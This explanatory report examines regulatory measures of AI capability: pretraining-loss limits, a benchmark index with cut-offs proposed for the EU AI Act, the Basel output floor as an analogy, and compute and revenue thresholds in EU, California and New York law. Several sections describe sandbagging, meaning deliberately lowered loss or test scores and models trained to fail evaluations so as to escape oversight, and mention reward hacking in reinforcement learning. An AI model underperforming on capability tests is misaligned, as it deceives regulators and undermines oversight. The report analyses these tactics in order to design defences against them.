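The two kinds of measure also show progress speeding up at different times. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that the best scores on Epoch AI's capability index began to rise about twice as fast during that period, around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. In 2026 the loss fell steeply, but METR found no matching break in Epoch AI's index or its own.

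METR researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as pages of written reasoning, and that gains in this skill raise benchmark results with little change in loss. Whatever the cause, an official would have missed the acceleration of 2024 by watching only the loss, and would have seen nothing unusual in early 2026 by watching only the indices.

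### Who can move the number

Another drawback Kaplan lists is that a developer can shift the loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. A limit on loss applies once a model is capable enough, so a developer who wants to avoid it needs a worse score, meaning a higher loss. Marketing gives developers a reason to score well on popular coding benchmarks, but not on loss, because customers do not compare companies' models by their loss.

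Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model built never to produce the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, and since the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its loss on ordinary text would be infinite too. That change would be obvious, but subtler ones would be enough. Suppose a model's loss is 0.69 and the rules require at least 0.70. The developer trains the model to give one correct token in every hundred a tenth of its usual probability, perhaps in comments that do not affect how a program runs. This adds 2.30/100 = 0.023 to the loss and brings it to 0.713. The model now meets the requirement and programs as well as before.

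To catch a company that deliberately raises its model's measured loss, Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want competent auditors to read the training code and data. The auditors might also train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Even then, it would sometimes be unclear whether the company had raised the loss on purpose. It might have sound engineering reasons to change how it splits text into tokens, or to train its model to predict several tokens at once, and these changes can also raise the measured loss. Davidmanheim thinks that pretraining loss is still harder to game than most plausible measures, but agrees that a company could easily sabotage its result on a known dataset.

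Companies' losses are difficult to compare even when everyone reports them honestly. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the negative log probabilities add up to 140 for each. One company splits the passage into 140 tokens and reports a loss of 1.0. The other splits it into 200 and reports 0.70. A minimum allowed loss of 0.75 would stop only the second company. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens easily solves this particular problem.

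The choice of test text is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A company's loss resembles a bank's internal model in that the company chooses the test, runs it and reports the result. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble one dataset for all the leading companies, but this would bring back the danger of common error. If the dataset consisted of computer code, for example, loss on it might be a poor measure of what any company's model had learned about biology.

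### Where the work would go

Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies barred from lowering the loss would put more effort into improving their models through reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns from rewards can find ways to earn them that its developers did not intend. A limit could therefore lead to models that are just as capable but harder to trust. Banks responded to Basel I in much the same way, by moving towards the riskiest loans within each category because the rule treated all loans in a category as equal.

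Companies would also keep finding better pretraining methods without using them. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic's reply makes the same point. Larsen and colleagues call this build-up of unused progress an *overhang*. Suppose a limit holds the loss at 0.70 for a year while researchers find methods that would have lowered it by another 0.15, about the rate METR measured for 2026. When the limit ends, or a company breaks it, the next model could go straight to 0.55, if a loss that low is possible, and nobody would have had the chance to study weaker models along the way. Someone could also steal the unused methods and apply them elsewhere. If gw is right about OpenAI's two lost years, the curve for 2026 already gives some idea of how fast stored-up progress can take effect.

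Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply. They argue that almost any way of slowing AI development creates an overhang, and that the slowdown does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained. They expect that others would notice blatant gaming and that companies could then amend the standard. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of better training methods.

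How much a cap on pretraining loss would slow AI progress depends on how far later training can improve the pretrained models that companies already have. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that these models are good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. Such systems could probably build even smarter ones despite the cap. If later training stops producing gains before that point, the cap would slow progress considerably. Nobody has the evidence to settle this yet, which is a reason to treat a loss limit as one part of a regulatory scheme.

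### Questions to ask of any measure

A regulator can learn a lot about a proposed measure before any company has a reason to game it. The table compares pretraining loss with training compute, the measure EU law already uses.

| Question | How to find out | Pretraining loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is missing from the measure? | Look for models with equal scores and unequal abilities | Gains from later training | Gains from better methods |
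| Where will effort move? | Ask engineers how they would improve a model without changing its score | Reinforcement learning | More efficient training |
| Who can alter the result? | List every choice that affects the number, and who makes it | The developer, through training choices, tokens and test format | The developer, though hardware records make this harder |
| Can companies be compared? | Have one outsider measure several companies' models | Only with a shared text and a common unit | Largely |

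Neither measure would have distinguished GPT-4o from o1 at the end of pretraining, so anyone who relies on either needs a way to cover models that improve after that point.

Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed measuring the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power, with independent evaluators inside the company monitoring the figures. These measures are closer to the dangers that worry both companies. They also require more judgement than pretraining loss, which anyone can reproduce by averaging the same logarithms, because honest evaluators can disagree about how much of a research project an AI system did.

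## Turning test results into a score and a cut-off

A rule that draws on several tests but has only one cut-off needs a way to combine the results into one number. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out such a method for the EU AI Act, with a formula, an example cut-off and instructions for testing. The paper was written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, but it is not Commission policy. It leaves open whether the method is suitable for legal classification.

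The method is meant to identify models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classifies these models as having systemic risk and gives their developers extra duties.

### From four scores to one

The researchers ran 33 models on four public benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has ten-option multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. GPQA-diamond has 198 science questions, some of which take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 tests mathematics, and HumanEval contains 164 short programming tasks. A full version of the index would add two tests of longer software and machine-learning work.

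To combine the scores, they used *principal component analysis*, a statistical method for summarising measurements that tend to rise and fall together. With only two benchmarks, each model would be a dot on a chart, with one score on each axis. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the other, so the dots would form a long, sloping cloud. Principal component analysis finds the line that runs along the cloud's length. A model's position on this line, called its first principal component, replaces its two scores. The calculation works the same way with four benchmarks.

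Before looking for the line, the researchers subtracted each benchmark's average and divided by its spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered scores would not dominate. The result simplifies to:

Total = 2.60a + 3.27b + 2.30c + 1.98d − 5.25

Here a, b, c and d are a model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, written as decimals (73.5% becomes 0.735). Subtracting 5.25 sets the average of the 33 models to zero without changing their order. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' scores on it were closest together. Once the benchmarks are on a common scale, they count almost equally, with shares between 23% and 26%. The first component accounts for 69% of the variation among the models, so the total leaves out the other 31%.

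As an illustrative cut-off, the authors took the total of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is 0.99. These are the results for that model and three others:

| Model | Rank of 33 | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 3 | 73.9% | 59.6% | 88.0% | 93.9% | 2.525 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.993 |
| Mistral Large | 10 | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.942 |
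| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.658 |

For GPT-4o, the formula gives 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98. The total in the table is slightly higher because the researchers calculated it before rounding the multipliers. If a legislator copied the rounded formula and the cut-off of 0.99 into law, GPT-4o would fall below its own cut-off.

The choice of reference model matters more than any detail of the formula. Nine of the 33 models reach GPT-4o's total, but only two reach the 2.79 of o1-preview, another OpenAI model. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the regulator and note that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of which models count as general-purpose, also sets no numerical thresholds. Both teams are right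 to leave these decisions open, because the statistics can rank models but do not measure the harm that a model at a given rank could do.

### Three questions below the line

Mistral Large scores 0.051 below GPT-4o. Each correct GPQA-diamond answer adds 3.27/198 = 0.0165 to the score, so about three more correct answers would have closed the gap.

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its makers could have written, so a model's score depends partly on whether that sample happens to suit it. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the typical size of this chance variation, called the *standard error*, is √(p(1 − p)/n). On GPQA-diamond, Mistral Large's standard error is √(0.419 × 0.581/198), which is 3.5 percentage points, or about seven questions. Across all four benchmarks, the standard error of Mistral Large's total is about 0.13, more than twice the distance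 between that total and the cut-off.

GPT-4o's total has a similar error, but both models answered the same questions, and an easy set usually helps both. The comparison is therefore more precise than if each model had taken a separate test. GPT-4o got 87 GPQA-diamond questions right and Mistral Large got 83. If their successes were unrelated, exactly one model would be right on about 97 questions, and the standard error of the gap between their scores would be √97, or about ten questions. If exactly one model were right on only 40 questions, the standard error would be √40, or about six. Even then, a gap of four questions could easily be luck.

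A regulator can take advantage of this by retesting the reference model whenever the questions change and by keeping every model's answer to every question. That would still not be enough to rank these two models reliably. If their luck on the four benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap between their totals is again about 0.13. If the measured gap is the true one, a new set of questions would reverse their order about one time in three.

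The order of GPT-4o and Mistral Large also depends on the weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a simpler version of the index, in which the benchmarks count equally or the regulator sets the weights. With equal weights, GPT-4o averages 63.8% and Mistral Large 63.5%. If the regulator raised the weight of mathematics from 25% to 29% and split the rest equally among the other benchmarks, Mistral Large would score higher. A company near the cut-off would therefore have good reason to lobby over a few percentage points of weight.

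### A strong model near the bottom

DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, ranks 31st of 33. It kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is based, ranks fifth. The paper acknowledges the problem and describes its table as a proof of concept, but a regulator could make the same mistake with a test it believed to be sound.

R1's total is about 28 standard errors below the cut-off, so no reasonable allowance for sampling error would have caught the mistake, but a simple plausibility check would have. GPQA-diamond questions have four options, so guessing yields about 25%, yet R1 scored 7.1%. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, scored 1.5% on the same test but 80.5% on HumanEval. Implausibly high scores should be checked too. The table lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly above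 o1-preview. The authors estimated a few missing entries statistically, which may explain this figure.

A rule should therefore treat a score far below chance as invalid and require a retest. It should also require developers to report how many questions a model left unanswered. The paper's testing instructions specify the prompt style, the number of runs and the randomness of the model's answers, but not the maximum answer length, which is the setting that ruined R1's result.

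### The early exit

To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose running the tests in stages, with cut-offs they call illustrative. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is exempt at once. The others take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the minimum scores are 40% and 45%. Only models that pass this stage take the remaining tests and receive a total score.

The first stage makes it easier for a strong model to gain an exemption by deliberately doing worse on one test, which is hard to do under the weighted total alone. If o1-mini's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 73.9% to 64.9%, it would be exempt, even though its total would have dropped by only 2.60 × 0.09 = 0.23, to about 2.29. That is more than twice the cut-off and still the third-highest total in the table. Without the first stage, its MMLU-Pro score would have to fall to 15% to bring the total below GPT-4o's. Its GPQA-diamond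 score would have to fall to 13%, which is worse than guessing and would reveal that the model was failing on purpose.

The second stage is also ambiguous. It would exempt a model that scores "lower than 40% and 45% respectively", which could mean that one low score is enough or that both are needed. A legal text would have to specify which. Requiring low scores on all three of these tests before exempting a model would largely solve both problems. In the example, o1-mini would then not have been exempted, because it scored 88% in mathematics. The extra cost would be small, since the paper describes GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 as cheap to run.

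Running fewer tasks to save money can also make a score less precise. One suggestion for the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified is to use 50 tasks instead of all 500. For a model that solves half the tasks, this raises the standard error from 2.2 percentage points to 7.1.

### How much the ranking changes

The authors checked whether their ranking stays stable when the data change. They added random noise to the scores, removed benchmarks and removed models. They then compared the new rankings with the original using *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses.

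Noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points reversed the order of nine of the 528 pairs formed by the 33 models, giving a tau of 0.966. Noise of 5 points reversed 23 pairs, giving a tau of 0.913. Tau stayed at 0.913 or higher when any one benchmark was removed, but fell to between 0.80 and 0.88 when only two of the four were kept. When the researchers recalculated the ranking after removing 20 models at random, tau averaged 0.978.

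They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they call the analysis preliminary. The last result shows that the ranking depends little on which of these models are in the table. But most pairs consist of a strong model and a much weaker one, so noise would rarely change their order, whereas a legal rule is most likely to misclassify the few models near the cut-off.

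Noise of 2.5 points on every benchmark shifts a total by about 0.13, no more than the sampling error calculated above, although the paper describes its noise as large. With the mildest noise tested, Mistral Large would cross GPT-4o's original total about one time in three. It would have been more useful to a regulator to count how many models change sides of the cut-off. The noise was also random, so it raised scores as often as it lowered them, whereas a developer trying to escape a duty would only lower them.

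### Updates every six months

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the cut-off and the testing instructions every six months. They would drop a benchmark once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum, and let the regulator assume a lower maximum if some of the benchmark's questions are faulty. Their own selection needs such updates. They suspected that HumanEval was already saturated by May 2025, and MATH-level-5 and SWE-bench Verified have since lost most of their value too.

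Updating the cut-off is harder. It is meant to separate the least capable of the "most advanced" models from the most capable of the rest, so the regulator must decide which existing models are the most advanced before setting the cut-off. The score therefore does little to help classify those models. It is more useful for models released in the following six months.

Each rise in the cut-off also exempts older models from regulatory duties. A model that can help an attacker in January can still do so in July, even if stronger models have raised the cut-off above its score. Older models drop out because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models. The comparison makes some sense for unknown risks, since researchers understand older models better and defenders have had time to prepare. For a known danger, such as help with making a weapon, a fixed level of ability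 is a better basis for a duty.

### Answers to gaming

A high enough score on the index would trigger the duties, so a developer that wants to avoid them needs a low score. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways to get one. A developer could train the model to do badly on the tests or test a capable model half-heartedly.

One proposed deterrent to scoring low on purpose is reputation, since customers may conclude that a model with a low score is weak. But developers stop advertising a benchmark once every leading model does well on it, and a low score then does them little harm. Publishing all official results would strengthen this deterrent.

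The proposal would also forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and would rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect violations. This ban is worth having but would be hard to enforce. Because the benchmarks have to be public for developers to run them, the questions can enter training data by accident. A developer could also train on similar questions without using any from the test.

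They propose detailed instructions for the question-and-answer benchmarks to prevent half-hearted testing. They admit that tests in which a model uses software tools leave more room for it. For these tests they recommend a few basic tools and argue that the best possible set-up is unnecessary because the index only has to compare models. But a basic set-up may hold some models back more than others, as R1's token limit did, which would make the comparison wrong too.

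Their best answer is to let the regulator repeat the test. If the regulator gets substantially better results with the methods the developer claims to have used, the regulator's result counts, without any need to prove that someone cheated. However, the proposal does not define "substantially", and repeating the same methods would not expose a model that had learned to fail the test, since it would fail for the regulator too.

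### Setting the cut-off from the cost of mistakes

A cut-off can cause two kinds of error. It can exempt a model that should have the duties, or impose them on one that should not. Suppose that GPT-4o's level is where the duties become worthwhile. Let p be the probability, given a model's score, that its true ability is above that level. If wrongly exempting a model costs M and wrongly including one costs F, including it is cheaper on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

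p > F/(F + M)

If wrongly exempting a model is nine times as bad as wrongly applying the duties to one, the duties should apply whenever p exceeds 1/10. With a standard error of 0.13, and assuming that nearby levels of true ability are equally likely before the test, p reaches 1/10 at a total of about 0.82. The table gives the results for other ratios.

| Cost of wrongly exempting a model, compared with wrongly including one | Apply the duties if p exceeds | Cut-off |
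|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 0.99 |
| 4 times | 20% | 0.88 |
| 9 times | 10% | 0.82 |
| 20 times | 5% | 0.77 |

A regulator can use this method without knowing exactly how much worse one mistake is than the other. If it cannot decide whether a wrong exemption is four or twenty times as bad as the opposite mistake, it only has to choose between cut-offs of 0.88 and 0.77, and Mistral Large scores above both. A safety pass mark needs the opposite adjustment. The worse mistake there is to let a model through on a lucky score, so the cut-off should be above the level of safety that the regulator wants.

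The consequences of an error also depend on the duty the score triggers. Notifying an authority takes little effort, so the cut-off for notification can be low. Delaying a release unnecessarily does far more harm. If both duties depend on the same score, they should have different cut-offs.

The standard error of 0.13 accounts only for chance in the choice of questions. Weak prompts, truncated answers and sandbagging all lower a model's score, and few things raise it when the developer wants to stay below a trigger. This is a reason to set the trigger somewhat lower than the table suggests.

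### A grey zone

The regulator can also set a *grey zone* around the cut-off, where a result leads to more testing instead of a decision. With the same standard error, if the zone runs from 0.78 to 1.20, a model outside it has less than a 5% chance of being on the wrong side of the cut-off through luck in the questions. Only four of the 33 models fall into this zone: GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. The regulator could decide the other 29 cases from the score alone, after checking for failed tests like R1's.

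Further testing should use new questions. Averaging three runs, as the paper recommends for most of the benchmarks, reduces the randomness in a model's answers but not the error from the choice of questions. To halve that error, the regulator needs four times as many questions, or 792 instead of 198 for GPQA-diamond.

Developers can aim for either edge of a grey zone, but they gain less than they would at a single cut-off, because crossing one edge changes only whether the regulator looks more closely. Regulators must also specify which duties apply during the extra tests. If a wrong exemption is worse than wrongly imposing the duties, the duties should apply in the meantime.

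### How the Commission uses capability evidence

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use capability tests mainly to decide whether a developer can escape a presumption based on training compute. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the compute threshold or it learns that the model will. A benchmark result cannot trigger this duty unless the Commission first adds benchmarks to the law through a delegated act.

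When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It should support this with benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's size, training data, training methods and expected use of tools. Officials weigh all this together with how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold. They do not use a fixed capability level, because they expect the standard to rise as models improve. Safeguards do not count as an argument, because a model with safeguards still has risks that its developer must manage.

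The developer bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which leaves a wide margin in favour of caution. A company whose model scored slightly below a leading competitor's would probably keep its duties, because a small difference is weak evidence. The duties continue during the review. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the original information turns out to be misleading.

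In its published answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission also says that it may take uncertainty into account in its decisions and set conditions for a later reassessment. Officials can therefore treat a close case as provisional, much as they would in a grey zone. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

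This procedure gives developers a reason to report low scores to the Commission while advertising high ones to customers. Officials can compare the two, and a description of the model's size and training makes an implausibly low score easier to spot. Forecasts are harder to check because the finished model does not exist yet.

The Commission can also use capability evidence to designate individual models below the compute threshold. The developer must then wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

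The European Commission may rely more on benchmarks in future. It lists developing benchmarks for classifying models with systemic risk among the tasks of its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. When the Joint Research Centre published the proposed index and five other studies in October 2025, the Commission expected the findings to inform its work on the Act. If a score on the index triggered classification, the Commission would have to decide in advance how to treat a model scoring 0.05 below the cut-off. Under the current procedure, the developer of a model above the compute threshold has to show why such a score should exempt the model from classification.

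## Keeping a minimum that a good score cannot remove

A cautious cut-off makes it less likely that a dangerous model will be exempted from regulatory requirements, but a model that is exempted is usually exempted from all of them. Bank supervisors faced a similar problem with banks' internal risk models and responded with the output floor, which limits how far those models can lower a bank's required capital.

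### How the output floor works

A bank with internal models calculates its risk-weighted assets with them and again with the supervisors' standard risk weights. It then uses the model's result (M) or 72.5% of the standard result (S), whichever is higher:

Risk-weighted assets = max(M, 0.725 × S)

Suppose the standard method gives 100 and the bank's model gives 50.

| Step | Without the floor | With the floor |
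|---|---|---|
| Result of the standard method | 100 | 100 |
| Result of the internal model | 50 | 50 |
| Lower limit | none | 72.5 |
| Risk-weighted assets that count | 50 | 72.5 |
| Capital at 8% | 4.0 | 5.8 |

The standard method alone would require 8.0, so the model still saves the bank 2.2, but no longer 4.0.

Each point a bank takes off the model's result saves 0.08 of capital until the result reaches 72.5, and further reductions save nothing. A bank whose honest result is 80 can therefore still save 0.6 by understating its estimates, while a bank whose honest result is 70 has no reason to do so.

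The floor limits the size of an error without detecting it. Two banks could both have 100 under the standard method. One has very safe borrowers and an accurate model result of 50, and the floor makes it hold 1.8 more capital than it needs. The other should report 100 but reports 75, so it holds 2.0 too little, and the floor does not affect it.

A bank can also hide a large error in one portfolio behind honest figures in another, because the floor applies to the total. Suppose company loans and home loans each come to 50 under the standard method, and the bank's models give 25 and 50. The total of 75 is above the floor, even though the bank has halved the figure for companies. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) therefore added minimum values for the models' inputs, such as the probability of default. It also stopped banks from using the most flexible type of model for large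 companies and financial institutions. But the minimum probability of default for companies is only 0.05%, just under the average that German banks reported for their safest loans, and those loans defaulted far more often than reported.

### One agreement, three versions

An earlier floor relied on the old Basel I weights, and countries interpreted it differently. According to the Bundesbank's *Basel III reform*, the level of its replacement was the last open issue in the 2017 negotiations. *Basel III global framework*, from the German financial supervisor BaFin, calls the talks intensive and difficult. The agreement set the new floor at 50% for 2022, rising in steps to 72.5% in 2027. Until then, national supervisors could cap the resulting increase in a bank's risk-weighted assets at 25%.

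None of the three largest Western jurisdictions kept to this timetable. The EU introduced its floor on 1 January 2025 and will reach 72.5% in 2030, though some reliefs last longer. One covers loans to companies without a credit rating, which includes most European companies. The standard method normally gives these loans a weight of 100%, but until the end of 2032 EU law lets a bank use 65% in the floor calculation if its own model puts the company's default probability at 0.5% or less. This makes the floor depend on the estimates it was meant to constrain. At the full 72.5%, a bank that lowers its estimate from 0.6% to 0.5% reduces the floor on that loan from 72.5% of the loan's value to about 47%.

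The UK's rules start on 1 January 2027. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026) says the regulator delayed them by a year because it did not know when other major jurisdictions would act and was concerned about competitiveness and growth. PillarIQ's *Basel 3.1*, a guide for banks, says the UK floor phases in through to 2030.

The United States currently has a stricter rule than the Basel floor. Large banks calculate their capital under two methods and apply the higher result, as Mondaq's *Loosening the reins* describes, which amounts to a floor of 100%. In March 2026 US regulators proposed replacing this with a single calculation for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). The proposal would abolish internal models for loans, so a floor would have nothing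 to limit. Banks would still use some of their own judgement, because capital for company loans would vary with "bank assessments of corporate credit risk", according to staff in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026).

Banks would keep their models for trading risk, and here the proposal reverses the Basel rule. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who voted against it, objects in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026) that it drops the floor and makes the standard result a cap. For a bank that has only trading positions, worth 100 under the standard method, the two rules work like this:

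| Result of the bank's model | Basel agreement | US proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72.5 | 50 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 130 | 130 | 100 |

Under the US version, a bank gains whenever its model underestimates risk, but an unusually high risk estimate cannot raise the requirement above the standard amount. *US blows the floors off Basel III* points out that American regulators had fought hard for the floor in 2017. Their reversal immediately led to calls for the EU to follow, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026).

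Nine years after the agreement, the full floor does not apply in any of the three jurisdictions. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder (2026), in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). In *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026), the European Commission promises "clear proposals" on the floor, and Vasques (2026) reports that it is preparing its banking reforms for the first quarter of 2027.

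### What the floor costs

The European Banking Authority expects the number of EU banks constrained by the floor to rise from 2 at the end of 2025 to 33 under the full rules. It projects that the minimum requirement for Tier 1 capital, the part that can best absorb losses, will rise by 4.7% on average. If banks' balance sheets stayed as they are, their capital would eventually fall short by €12.7 billion, according to Mondo Visione's *The European Banking Sector Enters Period Of Geopolitical Uncertainty* (2026), which reproduces the authority's announcement. That is less than 1% of the roughly €1.7 trillion in common equity these banks hold.

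Other estimates are higher. *EU banks set for 6.7% capital hike on output floor tweaks removal* describes the possible capital increase when the EU's reliefs expire between 2030 and 2033. In the authority's simulation of a severe downturn, a full floor would have added more than €500 billion to the risk-weighted assets of 64 banks and lowered their capital ratios by 0.7 percentage points on average (*Full output floor would cut average CET1 ratio by 70bp*).

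How much protection the US loses without the floor is harder to say. Federal Reserve staff estimate that the March proposals, combined with changes to stress tests, would lower the largest banks' requirements by 4.8%, but that figure covers many changes, not just the missing floor. The staff expect an "immaterial" increase in the probability of bank failures, while Barr thinks the reductions would harm the banks' resilience.

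### Does the floor punish safe lending?

Once the floor determines a bank's capital, the bank has the same reason to prefer risky borrowers as it had under Basel I. The bank with a standard result of €100 million and a model result of €50 million has lent €25 million to very sound companies, which its model weights at 30%. Suppose it replaces these loans with loans to weaker companies, weighted at 120%. The standard result does not change, because all the companies are unrated. The model's result rises by 25 × 0.9 = 22.5, to €72.5 million. The bank has taken on more risk and earns more interest, but its required capital stays at €5.8 million.

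This objection is correct about the incentive, but the damage is limited. After the swap, the bank holds exactly the capital its own model requires for the riskier loans. If the bank takes on any more risk, the model's requirement exceeds the floor and the bank must hold more capital. The incentive becomes dangerous only if the model also underestimates risk.

Some safe lending may also move from banks to other lenders. Bowman argues in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026) that excessive requirements on low-risk activities have already pushed business to less regulated lenders. The European Commission has similar concerns about unrated companies and home loans, though it warns that easier mortgage rules could raise house prices where homes are scarce. Better standard categories would address much of this problem without removing the floor. The Basel Committee did this in 2017 when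 it replaced flat risk weights for property loans with more detailed ones.

Critics also object that the floor carries over the standard method's mistakes. The 27.5% discount keeps some of them from having any effect, because the floor doesn't apply until the standard result is more than 38% above the model's. If the standard method misses a risk, the floor is too low, but the bank's model may still give a higher result, which then counts. Protection fails when both miss the same risk. For example, a weight of 20% on top-rated mortgage securities would have produced a floor of only 14.5%, far too low for what happened in 2008.

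### Duties that a test score cannot remove

An AI regulator can borrow the idea by basing some duties on facts that test results can't change, such as training compute, spending, revenue or the number of users. The regulator then uses the score only to decide whether a developer has further duties. Duties can't be set as a percentage the way capital can, so the regulator has to choose which ones to keep. The best ones to keep are those that would expose a wrong score, such as reporting serious incidents, keeping records and giving outside evaluators access.

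In the following example, the rule, duties and figures are all invented. A test measures how much a model helps with cyberattacks, and a higher score means more danger. A developer with a score of 50 or more has five duties:

- reporting incidents and keeping records (€2 million a year)
- protecting the model against theft (€3 million)
- paying for an outside evaluation (€5 million)
- monitoring users for misuse (€20 million)
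- waiting three months before release (€30 million)

Lower scores remove duties, starting from the bottom of the list. Under the minimum, the first three duties always apply to a developer that has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model or has more than €500 million in annual revenue.

| Score | Duties under the score alone | Cost | Cost for a large developer with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
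| 50 or more | All five | €60 million | €60 million |
| 40 to 49 | First four | €30 million | €30 million |
| 30 to 39 | First three | €10 million | €10 million |
| 20 to 29 | First two | €5 million | €10 million |
| Below 20 | None | €0 | €10 million |

Suppose a large developer's model would score 55 in an honest test. Holding the score down to 35 saves the developer €50 million. If the regulator relies on the score alone, pushing it down to 15 saves another €10 million. With the minimum in place, that further drop saves nothing, so, as with the output floor, gaming stops paying beyond a certain point.

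In this example, however, the developer keeps five-sixths of the reward for gaming. To match the 72.5% in banking, the minimum duties would have to cost €43.5 million, and the score would then matter little. A cheap minimum is therefore a weak deterrent, but it is more useful for finding mistakes. Suppose ten dangerous models score below 20 and outside evaluators would recognise six of them. With the score alone, all ten reach the market without an outside evaluation. With the minimum, only four get past the evaluators, and their developers still have to report incidents.

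Some developers will pay to meet a minimum that their models don't need. A company that trains a very large but harmless video model would have to spend €10 million a year even if it scored 5. For a company with €500 million in revenue, this is 2% of revenue, a reasonable price for protection against a wrong score. A start-up with one big training run and no customers might not survive the expense, which is a reason to consider revenue as well as compute.

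### The EU's presumption

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations does not guarantee such a minimum, because a developer can try to rebut the presumption that a model above it has systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, all the extra duties for systemic-risk models end, including incident reporting and cybersecurity.

A lower layer of duties still applies to all general-purpose models, which the Commission's guidelines generally identify by training compute above 10²³ operations and the ability to generate text, images or video. Their developers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though developers of open-source models are excused from some of these duties. The duties are a real minimum because no safety score removes them, but they give the Commission little evidence about whether it was right to grant the exemption.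 The Commission could correct a mistake by designating the model again, but it would first have to learn of the mistake. Continuing to require incident reports after a successful rebuttal would place little burden on developers and make wrong exemptions easier to find.

### The tests in California and New York

California's SB 53 has no provision for rebuttal. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. All of them must publish a report when they release such a model and must report critical safety incidents. The heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A benchmark result cannot change a developer's training compute or revenue, so SB 53 comes closer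 to an output floor than the EU's presumption does. However, it lacks the other half of the design, because no score adds duties above the minimum.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses the same two tests. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It also covered some cheaper models made by *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one.

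Revenue is easy to audit and does not depend on how hard anyone tried on a test. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a company from avoiding the threshold by moving its model into a subsidiary with no sales. But revenue measures the ability to pay for compliance better than it measures danger, and a laboratory funded by investors can train a leading model years before it earns $500 million.

California's heavier duties apply only to companies that meet both conditions, so a company with billions in revenue has none of these duties if all its models stay below 10²⁶ operations. If meeting either condition were enough, the law would cover that company, but it would also cover large businesses that train only small, harmless models. A regulator could avoid covering those businesses by requiring both high revenue and compute above a much lower threshold.

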